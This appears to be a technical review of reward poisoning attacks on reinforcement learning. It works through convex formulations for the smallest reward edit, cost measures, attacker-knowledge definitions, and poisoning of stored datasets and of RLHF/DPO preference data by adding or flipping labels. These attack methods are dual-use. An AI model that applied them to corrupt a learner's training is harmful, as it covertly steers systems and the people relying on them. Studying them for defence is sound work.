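# White-box reward poisoning attacks on reinforcement learning, and their use as a benchmark for black-box attacks

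## Reinforcement learning, poisoned rewards and the attacker's knowledge

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent or learner, improves by trial and error. After each action, the agent's surroundings respond and it receives a number, called the reward, that measures how well it did at that step. Over many rounds, it shifts towards behaviour that earns more reward. In many applications the reward comes from people. Recommendation systems learn from clicks, purchases and viewing time, and conversational systems learn from the mood of users' replies. Anyone who can tamper with these signals can influence what the system learns.

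In a reward poisoning attack, the attacker changes the rewards that reach the learner during training so that it learns a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that the attacker picked beforehand. This target policy is written π†. *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* (Rakhsha, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a seller on a shopping platform who posts fake purchases and reviews so that the ranking system learns to promote the seller's product. *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) cites Tay, a chatbot that a group of Twitter users taught to make racist and misogynistic remarks soon after its release. Tay shows that people will corrupt a system that learns from them, but it is a loose fit because the users didn't need to calculate which rewards to change, or by how much.

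A white-box attacker knows the environment's rewards and how each action leads from one situation to the next, so it can work out the attack in advance. A black-box attacker starts without this knowledge and has to gather it by watching the learner. Researchers differ on where to draw the line between the two.

### The learner's problem

Nearly all of this research describes the environment as a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function R(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and transition probabilities P(s, a, s′) for then moving to state s′. It is called "Markov" because the next state depends only on the current state and action. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. A starting distribution gives the probability of beginning in each state.

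A small example environment has two states, A and B, and two actions: stay, which keeps the learner in its current state, and switch, which moves it to the other. The discount factor is 0.5, and the learner starts in A or B with equal probability. Staying in B gives a reward of 1, and every other choice gives 0. The best policy is therefore to go to B and stay there. The attacker wants the learner to go to A and stay there instead, so the target policy stays in A and switches in B, which differs from the best policy in both states.

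Comparing whole policies takes a single number for each. Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks*, build it from visit weights. Under a policy π, the weight of state s is

μ^π(s) = (1 − γ) · Σ γ^t · Pr(s_t = s), summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

and the factor (1 − γ) makes the weights add up to one. The policy's score is then its average reward under these weights:

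ρ^π = Σ μ^π(s) · R(s, π(s)), summed over the states.

Take the target policy. A learner that starts in B spends exactly one step there, the opening step, and that step carries half of the run's total weight. Half of all runs start in B. So B has weight 0.25 and A has 0.75, and since neither of the target actions pays anything, the score is 0. The same arithmetic for all four policies gives:

| In A | In B | Weight of A | Weight of B | Score |
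|---|---|---|---|---|
| switch | stay (best policy) | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| stay | stay | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| switch | switch | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| stay | switch (target policy) | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |

Rakhsha and colleagues (2021) leave the factor (1 − γ) out of the score, so the best policy here scores 1.5 on their scale instead of 0.75. The factor also changes the margin ε, the amount by which an attacker wants the target policy's score to beat every other policy's score under the poisoned rewards, so a margin of 0.1 on the unnormalised scale is 0.05 on the normalised one. Readers who take a formula from one paper to the other without adjusting for this will be off by a factor of two in this example, and by a factor of ten with a discount of 0.9.

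Both papers also require every state to have positive weight under every policy. The two-state environment meets this condition only because half the runs start in B. If every run started in A, the target policy would never visit B, so B would have zero weight and the policy's action there would no longer affect its score. When γ = 1, Rakhsha and colleagues (2020) replace discounted reward with average reward per step. The weights then become long-run shares of time, so the starting distribution can no longer make the condition hold.

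The score rates a policy, but a learner mostly needs to rate actions. The value V^π(s) is the discounted reward that a learner can expect from state s onwards if it follows π. The Q-value Q^π(s, a) is the same quantity for a learner that takes action a at once and follows π afterwards. An asterisk marks the values that go with the best policy, which satisfy

Q*(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s, a, s′) · max Q*(s′, a′),

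where the sum runs over next states s′ and the maximum over next actions a′.

In the example, staying in B forever earns 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2, so Q*(B, stay) = 2. Switching from A gives no immediate reward but leads to B, so Q*(A, switch) = 0.5 × 2 = 1. Staying in A for one step before switching gives Q*(A, stay) = 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and leaving B and then returning gives Q*(B, switch) = 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The target action is therefore worth 0.5 less than the best action in A and 1.5 less in B, and an attacker has to reverse both differences.

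A Q-value depends on the policy followed after the first step, and attack formulas differ in which policy they use. Staying in B is worth 2 if the learner then behaves optimally. If the learner instead follows the target policy after that step, it earns nothing more, so the same action is worth Q^π†(B, stay) = 1. Rakhsha and colleagues (2020) also subtract the policy's score from each reward before summing, which lowers all of that policy's Q-values by the same constant and leaves the gaps between actions unchanged.

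An agent that already has the whole MDP in hand can compute the best policy directly, and researchers call this planning, or the offline setting. An online learner starts without R and P and has to discover them by acting. The textbook method is Q-learning. The learner keeps a table with one estimate Q(s, a) for each state and action, and after each step it updates one entry:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · (r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)).

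Here r is the reward the learner has just received, s′ is the state it has reached, and the step size α sets how much weight the new evidence gets. The learner usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but with some small probability it picks an action at random, so that it keeps trying every action. Suppose it starts in B with every table entry at zero and α = 0.5. After it stays once, the entry for staying in B is 0.5. After it stays again, the entry is 0.875, and with further stays it approaches 2. The whole table converges to Q* if the step sizes shrink suitably, the learner never stops exploring, and nobody tampers with the rewards.

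Much of the theory assumes that the learner performs well but doesn't assume a particular algorithm. Regret is the total reward a learner has forgone so far by not following the best policy from the start. A no-regret learner's regret grows more slowly than the number of training steps. If regret grows with the square root of the number of steps, for example, a run four times as long has twice the total regret but half the regret per step. Rakhsha and colleagues (2021) list several algorithms with guarantees of this type, including UCBVI, whose regret grows at this square-root rate. For discounted problems, Rakhsha and colleagues (2020) instead count mistakes, which are steps on which the learner takes an action that no near-optimal policy would take. An attacker can exploit either guarantee by poisoning the rewards so that the target policy becomes the best one. Each departure from that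 policy is then a mistake, which a good learner learns to avoid.

### Test-time attacks and reward shaping

Much of the early work on attacking reinforcement learning studied test-time attacks, which don't interfere with training. The policy is already fixed, and the attacker manipulates what the agent perceives, for instance by changing a few pixels in a video game frame, so that the agent picks a bad action. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), also distinguishes attacks in the training phase from attacks in the inference phase.

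In the two-state environment, an attack on the agent's observations can produce the same behaviour as reward poisoning. Suppose the agent has trained on honest rewards and learned the best policy, which is to stay in B and switch from A. An attacker then swaps the labels, so that the agent observes B when it is in A and A when it is in B. The agent now stays in A and switches from B, as the target policy would, although its own policy has not changed. When the attacker stops, the agent goes straight back to B. An agent trained on poisoned rewards has instead learned to prefer A, and it keeps that preference until further training on honest rewards corrects it.

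Reward shaping is a closer relative, because it does change rewards during training. Designers use it to speed up learning, typically by paying small bonuses for progress towards a goal. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a kind of bonus that does this safely. Choose any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and add

F(s, s′) = γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

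to the reward for moving from s to s′. Along any run the discounted bonuses cancel in pairs, and what remains is −Φ of the starting state (for bounded potentials and γ below 1). The learner's actions have no effect on that remainder, so the ranking of policies cannot change.

An attacker who tried to lure the learner to A this way would fail. Set Φ(A) = 1 and Φ(B) = 0. The reward for switching from B to A rises from 0 to 0.5, but the reward for staying in A is now −0.5 a step, and the reward for switching out of A is −1. In A, the new Q* values are 0 for switching and −0.5 for staying. In B, they are 2 for staying and 0.5 for switching. The gaps are still 0.5 and 1.5. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* gives an intuition for this. A learner that receives potential-based bonuses makes the same updates as a learner without bonuses whose initial Q-values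 already include the potential.

A successful poisoning attack therefore has to use changes that no potential can produce. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also contains a converse result. Apart from rescaling all rewards by a positive factor, potential-based bonuses are the only changes guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged when nothing further is known about the environment. Other changes may still be harmless. A bonus of 0.1 for staying in B fits no potential, for example, but it doesn't change the best policy here. Designers can also poison their own systems, and Ng and colleagues traced some well-known "bugs" in shaping schemes to bonuses that were not potential-based. Zhang and colleagues note that their framework would work as well for a teacher who wants an agent to learn the right policy quickly as it does for an attacker.

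### What "white-box" covers

There are three separate things that an attacker might know: the environment, the learning algorithm, and the learner's current values.

An attacker who knows the environment can compute the Q* values above before training begins, and from them the gaps the attack must overturn. One who knows the algorithm can predict how far a given change will move the learner. For example, in Q-learning with a step size of 0.5, taking 1 off a reward lowers one entry of the table by 0.5. An attacker who can read the learner's table knows which action currently has the highest value, and therefore whether this step needs interference.

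Rakhsha and colleagues (2020) assume an attacker who knows the environment's original rewards and transitions but not the agent's algorithm or internal parameters. They assume only that the learner has a performance guarantee, either low regret or few suboptimal steps. Zhang and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the MDP, knows that the victim runs Q-learning and with which settings, and sees the current Q-table at every step. The attacker lacks only the future random draws. This knowledge lets their attack react to the learner as it learns.

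The meaning of "white-box" can shift within a single paper. Rakhsha and colleagues (2021) propose a black-box attack named U2 and compare it with a white-box one. Their review of earlier work defines a white-box attacker as having full knowledge of the MDP "or" the learning algorithm, but their baseline setup gives the attacker full knowledge of the MDP "and" the learner. The attack they use as the baseline comes from earlier work by Rakhsha and colleagues. It uses rewards, transitions and the performance guarantee, and they describe it as agnostic to the learning algorithm. An attacker could therefore compute their "optimal white-box attack" without knowing which algorithm the victim runs, so it is not necessarily the best attack available to someone with full knowledge of both the MDP and the learner.

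Other papers define the white-box attacker by its knowledge of the environment. *Provably Efficient Black-Box Action Poisoning Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Lai, 2021), which studies attacks that alter actions instead of rewards, describes the white-box attacker as one who knows the underlying MDP. *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Rangi et al., 2022) uses the same definition in its summary of the field, and adds that this line of work lets the attacker change rewards to any value. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong et al., 2026) also assumes that the white-box attacker knows the environment, and presents an attack meant to work against any no-regret learner.

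Sun, Huo and Huang (2020), in *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics*, reverse this usage. Their white-box attacker knows the learner's model and parameters but not the environment. They call an attacker who knows both "omniscient" and one who knows neither black-box. This usage has a reasonable precedent in the general classification of attacks on neural networks that Wu and colleagues describe. There the terms refer to knowledge of the model, and an image classifier has no environment to know about. In reinforcement learning, however, two papers can both describe white-box attacks even though their attackers have no knowledge in common. Sun and colleagues also classify the conference version of the 2020 work by Rakhsha and colleagues as an omniscient attack. Going by the extended version, where the attacker knows nothing about the learner's algorithm,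 that label overstates the attacker's knowledge.

The same confusion carries over into applied work. In *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS*, Tashman and Cherkaoui (2026) study an agent that controls a radio transmitter and a panel of small elements that steer the signal by reflection. Following Zhang and colleagues, they assume an attacker who knows the environment's MDP and the agent's "Q-learning algorithm". But the agent runs soft actor-critic, a deep-learning method that trains one neural network to choose actions and two more to estimate Q-values, rather than tabular Q-learning. The attack is a simple rule that flips the sign of the reward or shrinks it when the agent's estimated value exceeds a threshold. Tashman and Cherkaoui also describe this trigger as high recent average reward, which anyone who can see the rewards could check.

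In the paper's simulations, the rule harms the agent, and more so when a lower threshold triggers it more often. At one threshold, shrinking the rewards hurt learning more than reversing them did. But the rule doesn't use the transition probabilities and has no target policy. It would work just as well for an attacker who knew almost nothing, so the damage doesn't show how much full knowledge helps. The citations add to the confusion, because the paper cites the same reference for the full-knowledge assumption and, earlier, as the source for U2, the black-box attack.

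The label therefore gives very little information about an attack. For each paper, it is more useful to ask what the attacker is assumed to know and which parts of that knowledge the attack uses.

### Counting the cost of an attack

An attack that replaced every reward with an arbitrary number would be easy to design but easy to notice. Researchers therefore look for attacks that succeed while changing the rewards only a little, and they commonly measure the amount of change in three ways.

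The largest single change is the biggest difference between any reward in the environment and its poisoned version. Rakhsha and colleagues (2020) consider this the natural measure offline, where the attacker edits the reward function once and the agent then plans with it. Zhang and colleagues instead use it as a cap, letting their attacker change each reward by up to Δ without penalty.

The total change adds up the absolute differences over the whole of training, and suits an online attack, where each interference counts against the attacker. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues (2026) use the plain sum, while Rakhsha and colleagues (2020) divide it by the number of steps to get an average. T refers to episodes in the 2026 paper and to single steps in the 2020 one.

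The number of rounds off target measures how long the learner takes to adopt the target policy, and it also has two versions. Rakhsha and colleagues (2020) count the steps on which the learner's action differs from the target action. Zhang and colleagues count the rounds on which the learner's table fails to favour the target action in every state that the attacker cares about. Suppose a Q-learner in the two-state environment always chooses its action at random 10% of the time. Half of those random actions will be off target, so about 5% of all its actions will be off target however well the attack works. The first count therefore keeps growing even after the learner's table has settled on the target policy, while the second stops, so the same attack appears to fail 5% of the time by the first measure and to succeed completely by the second.

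The three measures can rank the same attacks in different orders. Suppose one attacker in the two-state environment adds 0.6 to the reward of each target action and subtracts 0.6 from each of the others. The target policy is then worth 1.2 from either state, and the best departure from it, staying in B for one extra step, is worth 1.0. A second attacker leaves the target actions alone and subtracts 1.5 from the rewards for switching in A and staying in B, so the target policy is worth 0 and every departure is worth less. Both attacks make the target policy the best one. Suppose also that the learner departs from it on 20 of the first 1,000 steps under each attack.

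| Measure | Every reward changed by 0.6 | 1.5 deducted from non-target actions |
|---|---|---|
| Largest single change | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Total change over 1,000 steps | 600 | 30 |
| Steps off target | 20 | 20 |

The uniform attack's largest change to any reward is less than half that of the other attack. Its total change is twenty times as large, because the attacker keeps changing rewards after the learner has adopted the target policy. The learner spends about the same number of steps off target under both attacks.

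There is also no fixed rate for converting one row into another. Multiplying the largest change by the steps off target happens to give the correct total change for the deductions, 30, but it gives 12 for the uniform change, whose total is 600. The comparison also depends on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward in the environment by ten leaves the learner with the same problem, but the largest change and the total change of an equivalent attack grow tenfold, while the steps off target do not change. Limits on rewards can rule out an attack entirely. The deduction of 1.5 leaves staying in B with a reward of −0.5, which the attacker could not send in a system that accepts only rewards between 0 and 1.

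Some papers set different limits or combine measures. Sun and colleagues limit how many training iterations the attacker may poison and how much may change within each one. An iteration is a whole batch of experience between two policy updates. Rakhsha and colleagues (2021) combine two common measures by adding a penalty λ for each off-target step to the change in reward, then averaging over all steps. Lower averages are better for the attacker. The analyst's choice of λ affects how far apart two attacks appear to be. With λ = 1, the uniform attack averages 0.62 per step and the deductions average 0.05. With λ = 1,000, the averages are 20.6 and 20.03, and the two attacks look almost equally good.

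## The smallest change to stored rewards

The simplest attacker to analyse edits the rewards once, either in the learner's reward function or in a stored dataset, and the learner then plans from the edited version. Because this attacker doesn't react to what the learner does, it only has to calculate the smallest edit that makes the target policy the best one.

The question is older than most work on poisoning. In *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (2020, the conference version of their work), Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues cite Zhang and Parkes (2008) and Zhang, Parkes and Chen (2009) as earlier examples of the same setup. This line of work is called policy teaching. The name also suits the attack, since Rakhsha and colleagues note that poisoning is mathematically equivalent to machine teaching, in which a teacher picks training material to lead a learner to a chosen result.

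Huang and Zhu (2019), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning Under Adversarial Manipulations on Cost Signals*, studied reward poisoning as a security problem, using an agent that minimises costs instead of maximising rewards. In one of their examples, a drone's cost depends on its GPS-measured distance from a destination, so anyone who can spoof the GPS signal can falsify the cost. They classify attackers by how much each attacker knows. An "omniscient" attacker knows the transition probabilities and the true cost of every action in every state, a "peer" sees only what the agent sees, an "ignorant" attacker sees only past costs, and a "blind" one sees nothing.

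Huang and Zhu's agent learns online, using Q-learning, but their main results carry over to stored rewards. They concentrate on attacks they call "stealthy", in which the same action in the same state always carries the same falsified cost, so the false costs form a fixed table. The name is a little misleading, because the changes can be enormous as long as they are consistent. Huang and Zhu prove that Q-learning converges under these false costs just as it would under true ones, provided the false costs are bounded. An attacker can therefore design the table as if the victim were planning directly from it.

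Huang and Zhu also describe a "robust region" around the true costs, within which no falsification can produce the target policy. This region exists because discounting limits how much a change in rewards can change the Q-values. If no reward changes by more than t, no Q-value can change by more than t + γt + γ²t + … = t/(1 − γ), which is 2t in the two-state environment. In the original Q* values, staying in B is worth 1.5 more than switching. An attacker can move each of these two values by at most 2t, which narrows the gap by at most 4t, so any attack whose largest change is below 0.375 must fail.

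### Finding the smallest edit

Write R for the original rewards and R̂ for the poisoned ones. Rakhsha and colleagues set the attacker the following problem:

minimise ‖R̂ − R‖ₚ over all reward functions R̂,

subject to ρ̂^π† ≥ ρ̂^π + ε for every policy π other than π†.

Here ρ̂ is the score under the poisoned rewards, and p determines how the attacker measures the size of a change to the rewards. With p = 1, the norm is the sum of the absolute changes over all state-action pairs. With p = 2, it is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and with p = ∞, it is the largest absolute change.

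The target policy must beat every other policy by ε. With |A| actions in each of |S| states, this gives |A|^|S| − 1 constraints, which is three in the two-state environment but about 10³⁰ in an environment with 100 states and two actions. Rakhsha and colleagues prove that if the target policy beats every neighbour policy by ε, it beats every other policy by ε. A neighbour policy differs from the target policy in exactly one state, so only |S|·(|A| − 1) constraints are needed. That is two in the two-state environment and 100 in the 100-state environment.

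This isn't obvious, because a policy that differs from the target in several states might outperform it even if no single change would. The original best policy in the two-state environment differs from the target in both states, so it is not a neighbour, and the shorter list has no constraint for it.

The following argument shows why it cannot slip through. Suppose the target policy beats all its neighbours. Then no single departure pays in any state, which is the usual test for an optimal policy, so the target policy is the best one and only the margin is still in doubt. Now take any policy that differs from the target in two or more states. Since it is worse than the target policy, there must be at least one state where moving it over to the target action raises its score. Make that change, and keep making such changes until only one difference is left. The score has risen at every step,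 and the policy has become a neighbour. The neighbour falls short of the target by at least ε, so the policy at the start of the chain falls short by at least as much. (The argument relies on the requirement that every state have positive visit weight.)

The problem is also convex, because the attacker changes only rewards. Visit weights depend on the transitions and the policy, so the attacker can compute them once from the original environment and treat them as constants. Both sides of each constraint are then weighted sums of the unknown rewards, and the norm being minimised is convex. In a convex problem, an edit that no small adjustment can improve is the smallest edit overall, and standard software can find it. Rakhsha and colleagues report run times of about 0.01 seconds for an environment with four states and 0.8 seconds for one with 100. The problem stops being convex if the attacker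 can also change the transitions, because the visit weights become unknowns too.

A solution always exists, because the attacker can deduct any amount from the rewards for non-target actions. Each deduction lowers one neighbouring policy's score without changing the target policy's.

### The two-state environment solved

Take a margin of ε = 0.1. The neighbour that departs in B stays in both states, with a weight of 0.5 on each. The target policy has weights of 0.75 on A and 0.25 on B, so the constraint is

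0.75·R̂(A, stay) + 0.25·R̂(B, switch) ≥ 0.5·R̂(A, stay) + 0.5·R̂(B, stay) + 0.1.

Collecting terms and multiplying by four gives

R̂(A, stay) + R̂(B, switch) − 2·R̂(B, stay) ≥ 0.4.

Under the original rewards the left side is −2, so the attacker has to raise it by 2.4. If no reward may change by more than t, the left side can rise by at most t from each of the first two terms and 2t from the third, or 4t in all, so t must be at least 0.6. The attacker reaches this minimum by raising the reward for each target action from 0 to 0.6 and cutting the reward for staying in B from 1 to 0.4.

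The other neighbour departs in A, and its constraint works out in the same way as

3·R̂(A, stay) − R̂(B, switch) − 2·R̂(A, switch) ≥ 0.4.

The edit already gives 1.2 on the left, so the reward for switching in A can stay at 0. The scores change as follows:

| In A | In B | Original score | Poisoned score |
|---|---|---|---|
| switch | stay (original best policy) | 0.75 | 0.3 |
| stay | stay | 0.5 | 0.5 |
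| switch | switch | 0 | 0.3 |
| stay | switch (target policy) | 0 | 0.6 |

The target policy now wins by exactly 0.1, and its closest rival is a neighbour, as the argument about chains of changes requires.

An attacker who minimises the total change instead of the largest single change would add 0.133 to the reward for staying in A and subtract 1.133 from the reward for staying in B. This changes two rewards instead of three and reduces the total change from 1.8 to 1.267, but it nearly doubles the largest change.

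Huang and Zhu also give conditions under which an attacker can obtain any policy by falsifying costs in only some of the states. In the example, access to either state is enough. An attacker who can change only the rewards in A has to raise the reward for staying there to 2.4, which draws the learner out of B even though staying in B still earns 1. An attacker who can change only the rewards in B does better by setting both to −0.4, a largest change of 1.4. Restricted access therefore requires larger changes here, but it doesn't prevent the attack.

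### Bounds on the cost

An attacker who knows the environment can simply solve the problem, so bounds on its cost are mainly useful for seeing what makes an environment easy or hard to attack. Rakhsha and colleagues build theirs from one quantity for each non-target action:

χ_ε(s, a) = (neighbour's score − target policy's score + ε) / (neighbour's visit weight in s),

or zero if this is negative. The numerator is the amount by which the neighbour's score has to fall. Every unit deducted from the reward for action a in state s lowers that score by the neighbour's visit weight in s, so the quotient is the deduction that does the job. In the example it is (0.5 + 0.1)/0.5 = 1.2 for staying in B and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for switching in A.

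For average reward, the case γ = 1, they prove that the size of the smallest edit lies between

(α/2) · (largest χ_ε) and ‖χ_ε‖ₚ.

The upper bound is the size of the change that makes all these deductions and leaves the target actions' rewards alone. The α in the lower bound measures how far the present choice can influence the next state. It is the smallest overlap between the next-state distributions of any two state-action pairs, where overlap is the total probability the two distributions have in common. If every choice leads to the same distribution, α is 1. If some two choices can never lead to the same state, α is 0 and the lower bound gives no information about the size of the change needed. A changed reward can help the attacker more when actions have lasting consequences, because it also alters the value of the choices that lead to it.

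The extended version by Rakhsha and colleagues covers discounted reward as well. For an attacker who leaves the transitions alone, its lower bound becomes

(1 − γ + γα)/2 · (largest χ₀),

where χ₀ leaves out the margin. Staying in A and staying in B never lead to the same state, so α is 0 in the example and the lower bound on the largest change is 0.25. The general upper bound in that version is awkward here. It depends on how long the target policy takes to travel between states, and since that policy never goes from A to B, the formula divides by zero. An attacker who changes only rewards can use the plain deductions, which give an upper bound of 1.2. The true minimum, 0.6, is more than twice the lower bound and half the upper one.

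Rakhsha and colleagues found a similar difference between the two kinds of attack in a simulated chain of four states. The required change to the rewards grew with the margin ε, and in some cases the unrestricted attack needed a much smaller change than the one that left the target rewards unchanged.

### When the rewards are in a dataset

In *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control*, Ma, Sun and colleagues (2019) studied a learner that has a log of T past steps instead of a reward function. Each step records a state, an action, a reward and the next state. The learner estimates the environment from this log and then plans as if the estimates were correct. The attacker can overwrite only the recorded rewards.

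This attacker must have read the log and know how the learner computes its estimates from it. It doesn't need to know the true environment, because the learner plans from its estimates even if they are wrong. The attacker is therefore white-box only in the loose sense that it fully knows the learner's estimate of the environment.

The first victim is a tabular certainty-equivalence learner. It takes the observed frequency of each transition as its probability and the average recorded reward for each state-action pair as its reward. The attacker looks for the smallest change to the recorded rewards that satisfies three sets of conditions:

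R̂(s, a) = the average of the poisoned rewards recorded for (s, a),

Q(s, a) = R̂(s, a) + γ · Σ P̂(s, a, s′) · Q(s′, π†(s′)),

Q(s, π†(s)) ≥ Q(s, a) + ε for every non-target action a.

The second line is the equation for Q*, with the target action's value in place of the maximum. This substitution is valid because the third line requires the target action to have the highest value. The substitution makes all the conditions linear, so Ma and colleagues also have a convex problem.

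Their ε is a margin between Q-values, while Rakhsha and colleagues use a margin between scores. The score margin equals the Q-value margin multiplied by the neighbour's visit weight in the state where it departs from the target policy. Both weights are 0.5 in the two-state environment, so a Q-value margin of 0.2 corresponds to a score margin of 0.1. With these margins and one record per state-action pair, the two programs have the same solutions.

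Ma and colleagues prove that the attack is always possible by choosing a Q-table in which every target action has value ε and every other action has value 0, then solving for the rewards that produce it. Each target action gets a reward of (1 − γ)ε, and every other action gets −γε. With γ = 0.5 and a margin of ε = 0.2, these rewards are 0.1 and −0.1. This construction would enforce any target policy under any transitions, but it is rarely the smallest change. In the two-state environment, it lowers the reward for staying in B by 1.1.

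The cost bounds depend on how far the target policy trails in the clean data. Let G be the largest lead that any non-target action has over the target action in the same state, plus ε. Ma and colleagues show that the cost of the best attack lies between

½(1 − γ) · G · n^(1/p) and ½(1 + γ) · G · T^(1/p),

where n is the number of records for the rarest state-action pair. The factor ½(1 − γ) comes from the same reasoning as the robust region: a reward change of t moves a gap between Q-values by at most 2t/(1 − γ). For the upper bound, imagine raising every target Q-value by G/2 and lowering every other by G/2, which closes all the gaps, and then working out which rewards would produce that table. In the example G is 1.5 + 0.2 = 1.7, so the largest change must lie between 0.425 and 1.275. This lower bound is better than the 0.25 from Rakhsha and colleagues, but still some way below 0.6.

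Under some measures, poisoning a longer log takes a larger total change, because the attacker has to move averages. If staying in B appears 100 times, the attacker can lower its average reward by 0.6 by subtracting 0.6 from every record or 60 from a single record, a total change of 60 either way. Ma and colleagues point out that an attacker who minimises the total change can often leave most of the log unchanged, and they suggest that such sparse attacks are harder to detect. That seems right when each state-action pair has only a record or two, but in a long log of rewards between 0 and 1, a single entry of −59 would be very easy to spot.

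Their second victim is a linear quadratic regulator, a standard controller for physical systems. The next state is a linear function of the current state and the control signal, plus noise, and the loss is quadratic. The best policy is therefore linear, and it multiplies the state by a matrix K and adds a constant vector k. The attacker has less freedom here because the learner can adopt only those linear policies that are optimal for some quadratic loss. To avoid impossible targets, Ma and colleagues choose a loss for the attacker and use its best policy as the target. The exact attack is hard to compute because the learner's fitting step is itself an optimisation problem. They solve a stricter, convex version instead, so the attack they find works but may not be the smallest.

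They ran four experiments and measured both the attack and the clean rewards with the p = 2 norm:

| Experiment | Attacker's aim | Size of attack | Size of clean rewards | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two states, staying pays 1 | always move | 2 | 1.41 | 141% |
| Grid with one goal | take a different route | 2.64 | 21.61 | 12% |
| Grid with two goals | go to the more distant goal | 0.38 | 11.09 | 3% |
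| Simulated vehicle, 400 steps | stop at a different point | 0.73 | 112.94 | 0.6% |

All four attacks produced the target policy. In the first, the attacker swapped the rewards for staying and moving. Ma and colleagues also tried reward shaping in that environment, using the optimal values as the potential. The learner's values converged in one iteration, but the resulting policy was still the original best one. In the first grid, one change of 2.139 at the goal accounts for about two thirds of the squared cost.

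The small ratios that Ma and colleagues take as evidence that the attacks need only small changes depend on where the reward scale has its zero. Adding 100 to every reward in the first experiment would raise the value of every policy equally and leave the learner's problem unchanged. The attack would still have size 2, but the clean rewards would have size 201, and the ratio would drop from 141% to 1%. The vehicle result also depends on a mild target. The attacker wanted the vehicle to stop one unit away from its original destination, so the matrix K hardly changed and nearly all the difference was in the constant k. A target that required a different style of driving could have needed a much larger change to the rewards.

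### Rewards learned from human preferences

Many systems, including large language models, learn from comparisons in which people mark which of two responses they prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the learner fits a reward function to these labels and then looks for a policy that earns a high reward, usually without straying far from a reference policy such as the pretrained model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) fits the policy directly to the labels, without a separate reward function. In both cases, the attacker can add comparisons or flip existing labels, but it has no numerical rewards to edit.

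In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) counted how many comparisons an attacker needs to add. The attacker knows the environment, the learner, the reference policy and the clean dataset, and can construct a pair of responses whose features differ in any way it likes. This last assumption is hard to satisfy with a language model, because the attacker would have to find a second response at a prescribed distance and direction from the first in the model's internal representation.

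For RLHF without a reference policy, the derivation begins with the neighbour test. Because the fitted reward is a weighted sum of features, requiring the target policy to beat each neighbour puts linear conditions on the weights. The attacker finds the weights closest to the clean fit that satisfy these conditions, then adds copies of one comparison until the fit reaches them. Each copy's pull on the fit is at most about 0.278. The pull is weak if the fitted reward already separates the two responses widely or if the responses barely differ, and it peaks in between. With no clean data, only a penalty λ that keeps the weights small resists this pull. The attack then needs at most λ‖ω‖²/0.278 comparisons, rounded up, where ω is the vector of weights the attacker wants.

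For DPO, Nika and colleagues also prove a lower bound. Ignoring rounding and the attacker's tolerance, it is

λd²/0.278 − n,

where d is the distance between the parameters of the target and reference policies and n is the number of clean comparisons. They conclude that DPO becomes less vulnerable relative to RLHF as the target moves away from the reference. The direction is plausible, since DPO penalises that distance directly, but the bound has no force on large datasets. With λ = 1 and d = 10, it falls to zero once there are about 360 clean comparisons. Nika and colleagues acknowledge that it needs a distant target or a small dataset, and argue that real targets usually are distant.

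In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026), the attacker can flip labels but cannot add data. Yang, Xu and Lai write that, according to Nika and colleagues' earlier result, an attacker who adds comparisons needs a number that grows in proportion to the dataset. This overstates the result. Nika and colleagues' upper bounds show that this many comparisons are enough, but their lower bound for DPO shrinks as the dataset grows.

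Yang and colleagues study DPO with log-linear policies, in which the log-probability of a response is a weighted sum of its features, up to a constant for each prompt. Training stops where the gradient of the loss is zero. They show that flipping one label shifts this gradient by the difference between the two responses' features, multiplied by the label (+1 or −1) and by β, a setting of the learner. The shift does not depend on the learner's parameters. The original label contributes a term proportional to σ(−z), where σ is the logistic function in the loss, and the flipped label contributes a term in the opposite direction proportional to σ(z). The shift is the same everywhere because σ(−z) and σ(z) always add up to one.

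The attacker can therefore compute the gradient of the clean loss at the target policy and look for a set of flips whose shifts cancel it. If the gradient there becomes zero, training on the flipped data ends at the target. The attacker must know every comparison in the dataset, the features, the reference policy and the learner's settings, but doesn't need to know what people really prefer.

Finding the smallest set of flips is computationally hard in general, because each label is either flipped or not. There may also be no set of flips that works, because a finite dataset allows only a finite number of combined shifts. Attacks on reward tables, by contrast, always have a solution, because a stored reward can take any value. Yang and colleagues give conditions that rule out every attack with a given number of flips. They also show that an exact attack needs at least ‖g‖/(2β) flips, where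 g is the gradient to be cancelled. With β = 0.1 and a gradient of length 3, that is at least 15 flips.

Two search methods can choose which labels to flip. The first aims for the fewest flips by searching for a nearby point on a high-dimensional grid. The second is greedy and repeatedly picks the label whose shift is closest in direction to what is left to cancel. On 50 comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, both methods found the same seven flips. The first took 0.69 seconds and the second about 0.00014 seconds. The policy trained on the flipped data ended up 0.012 from the target and 0.224 from the policy trained on clean data.

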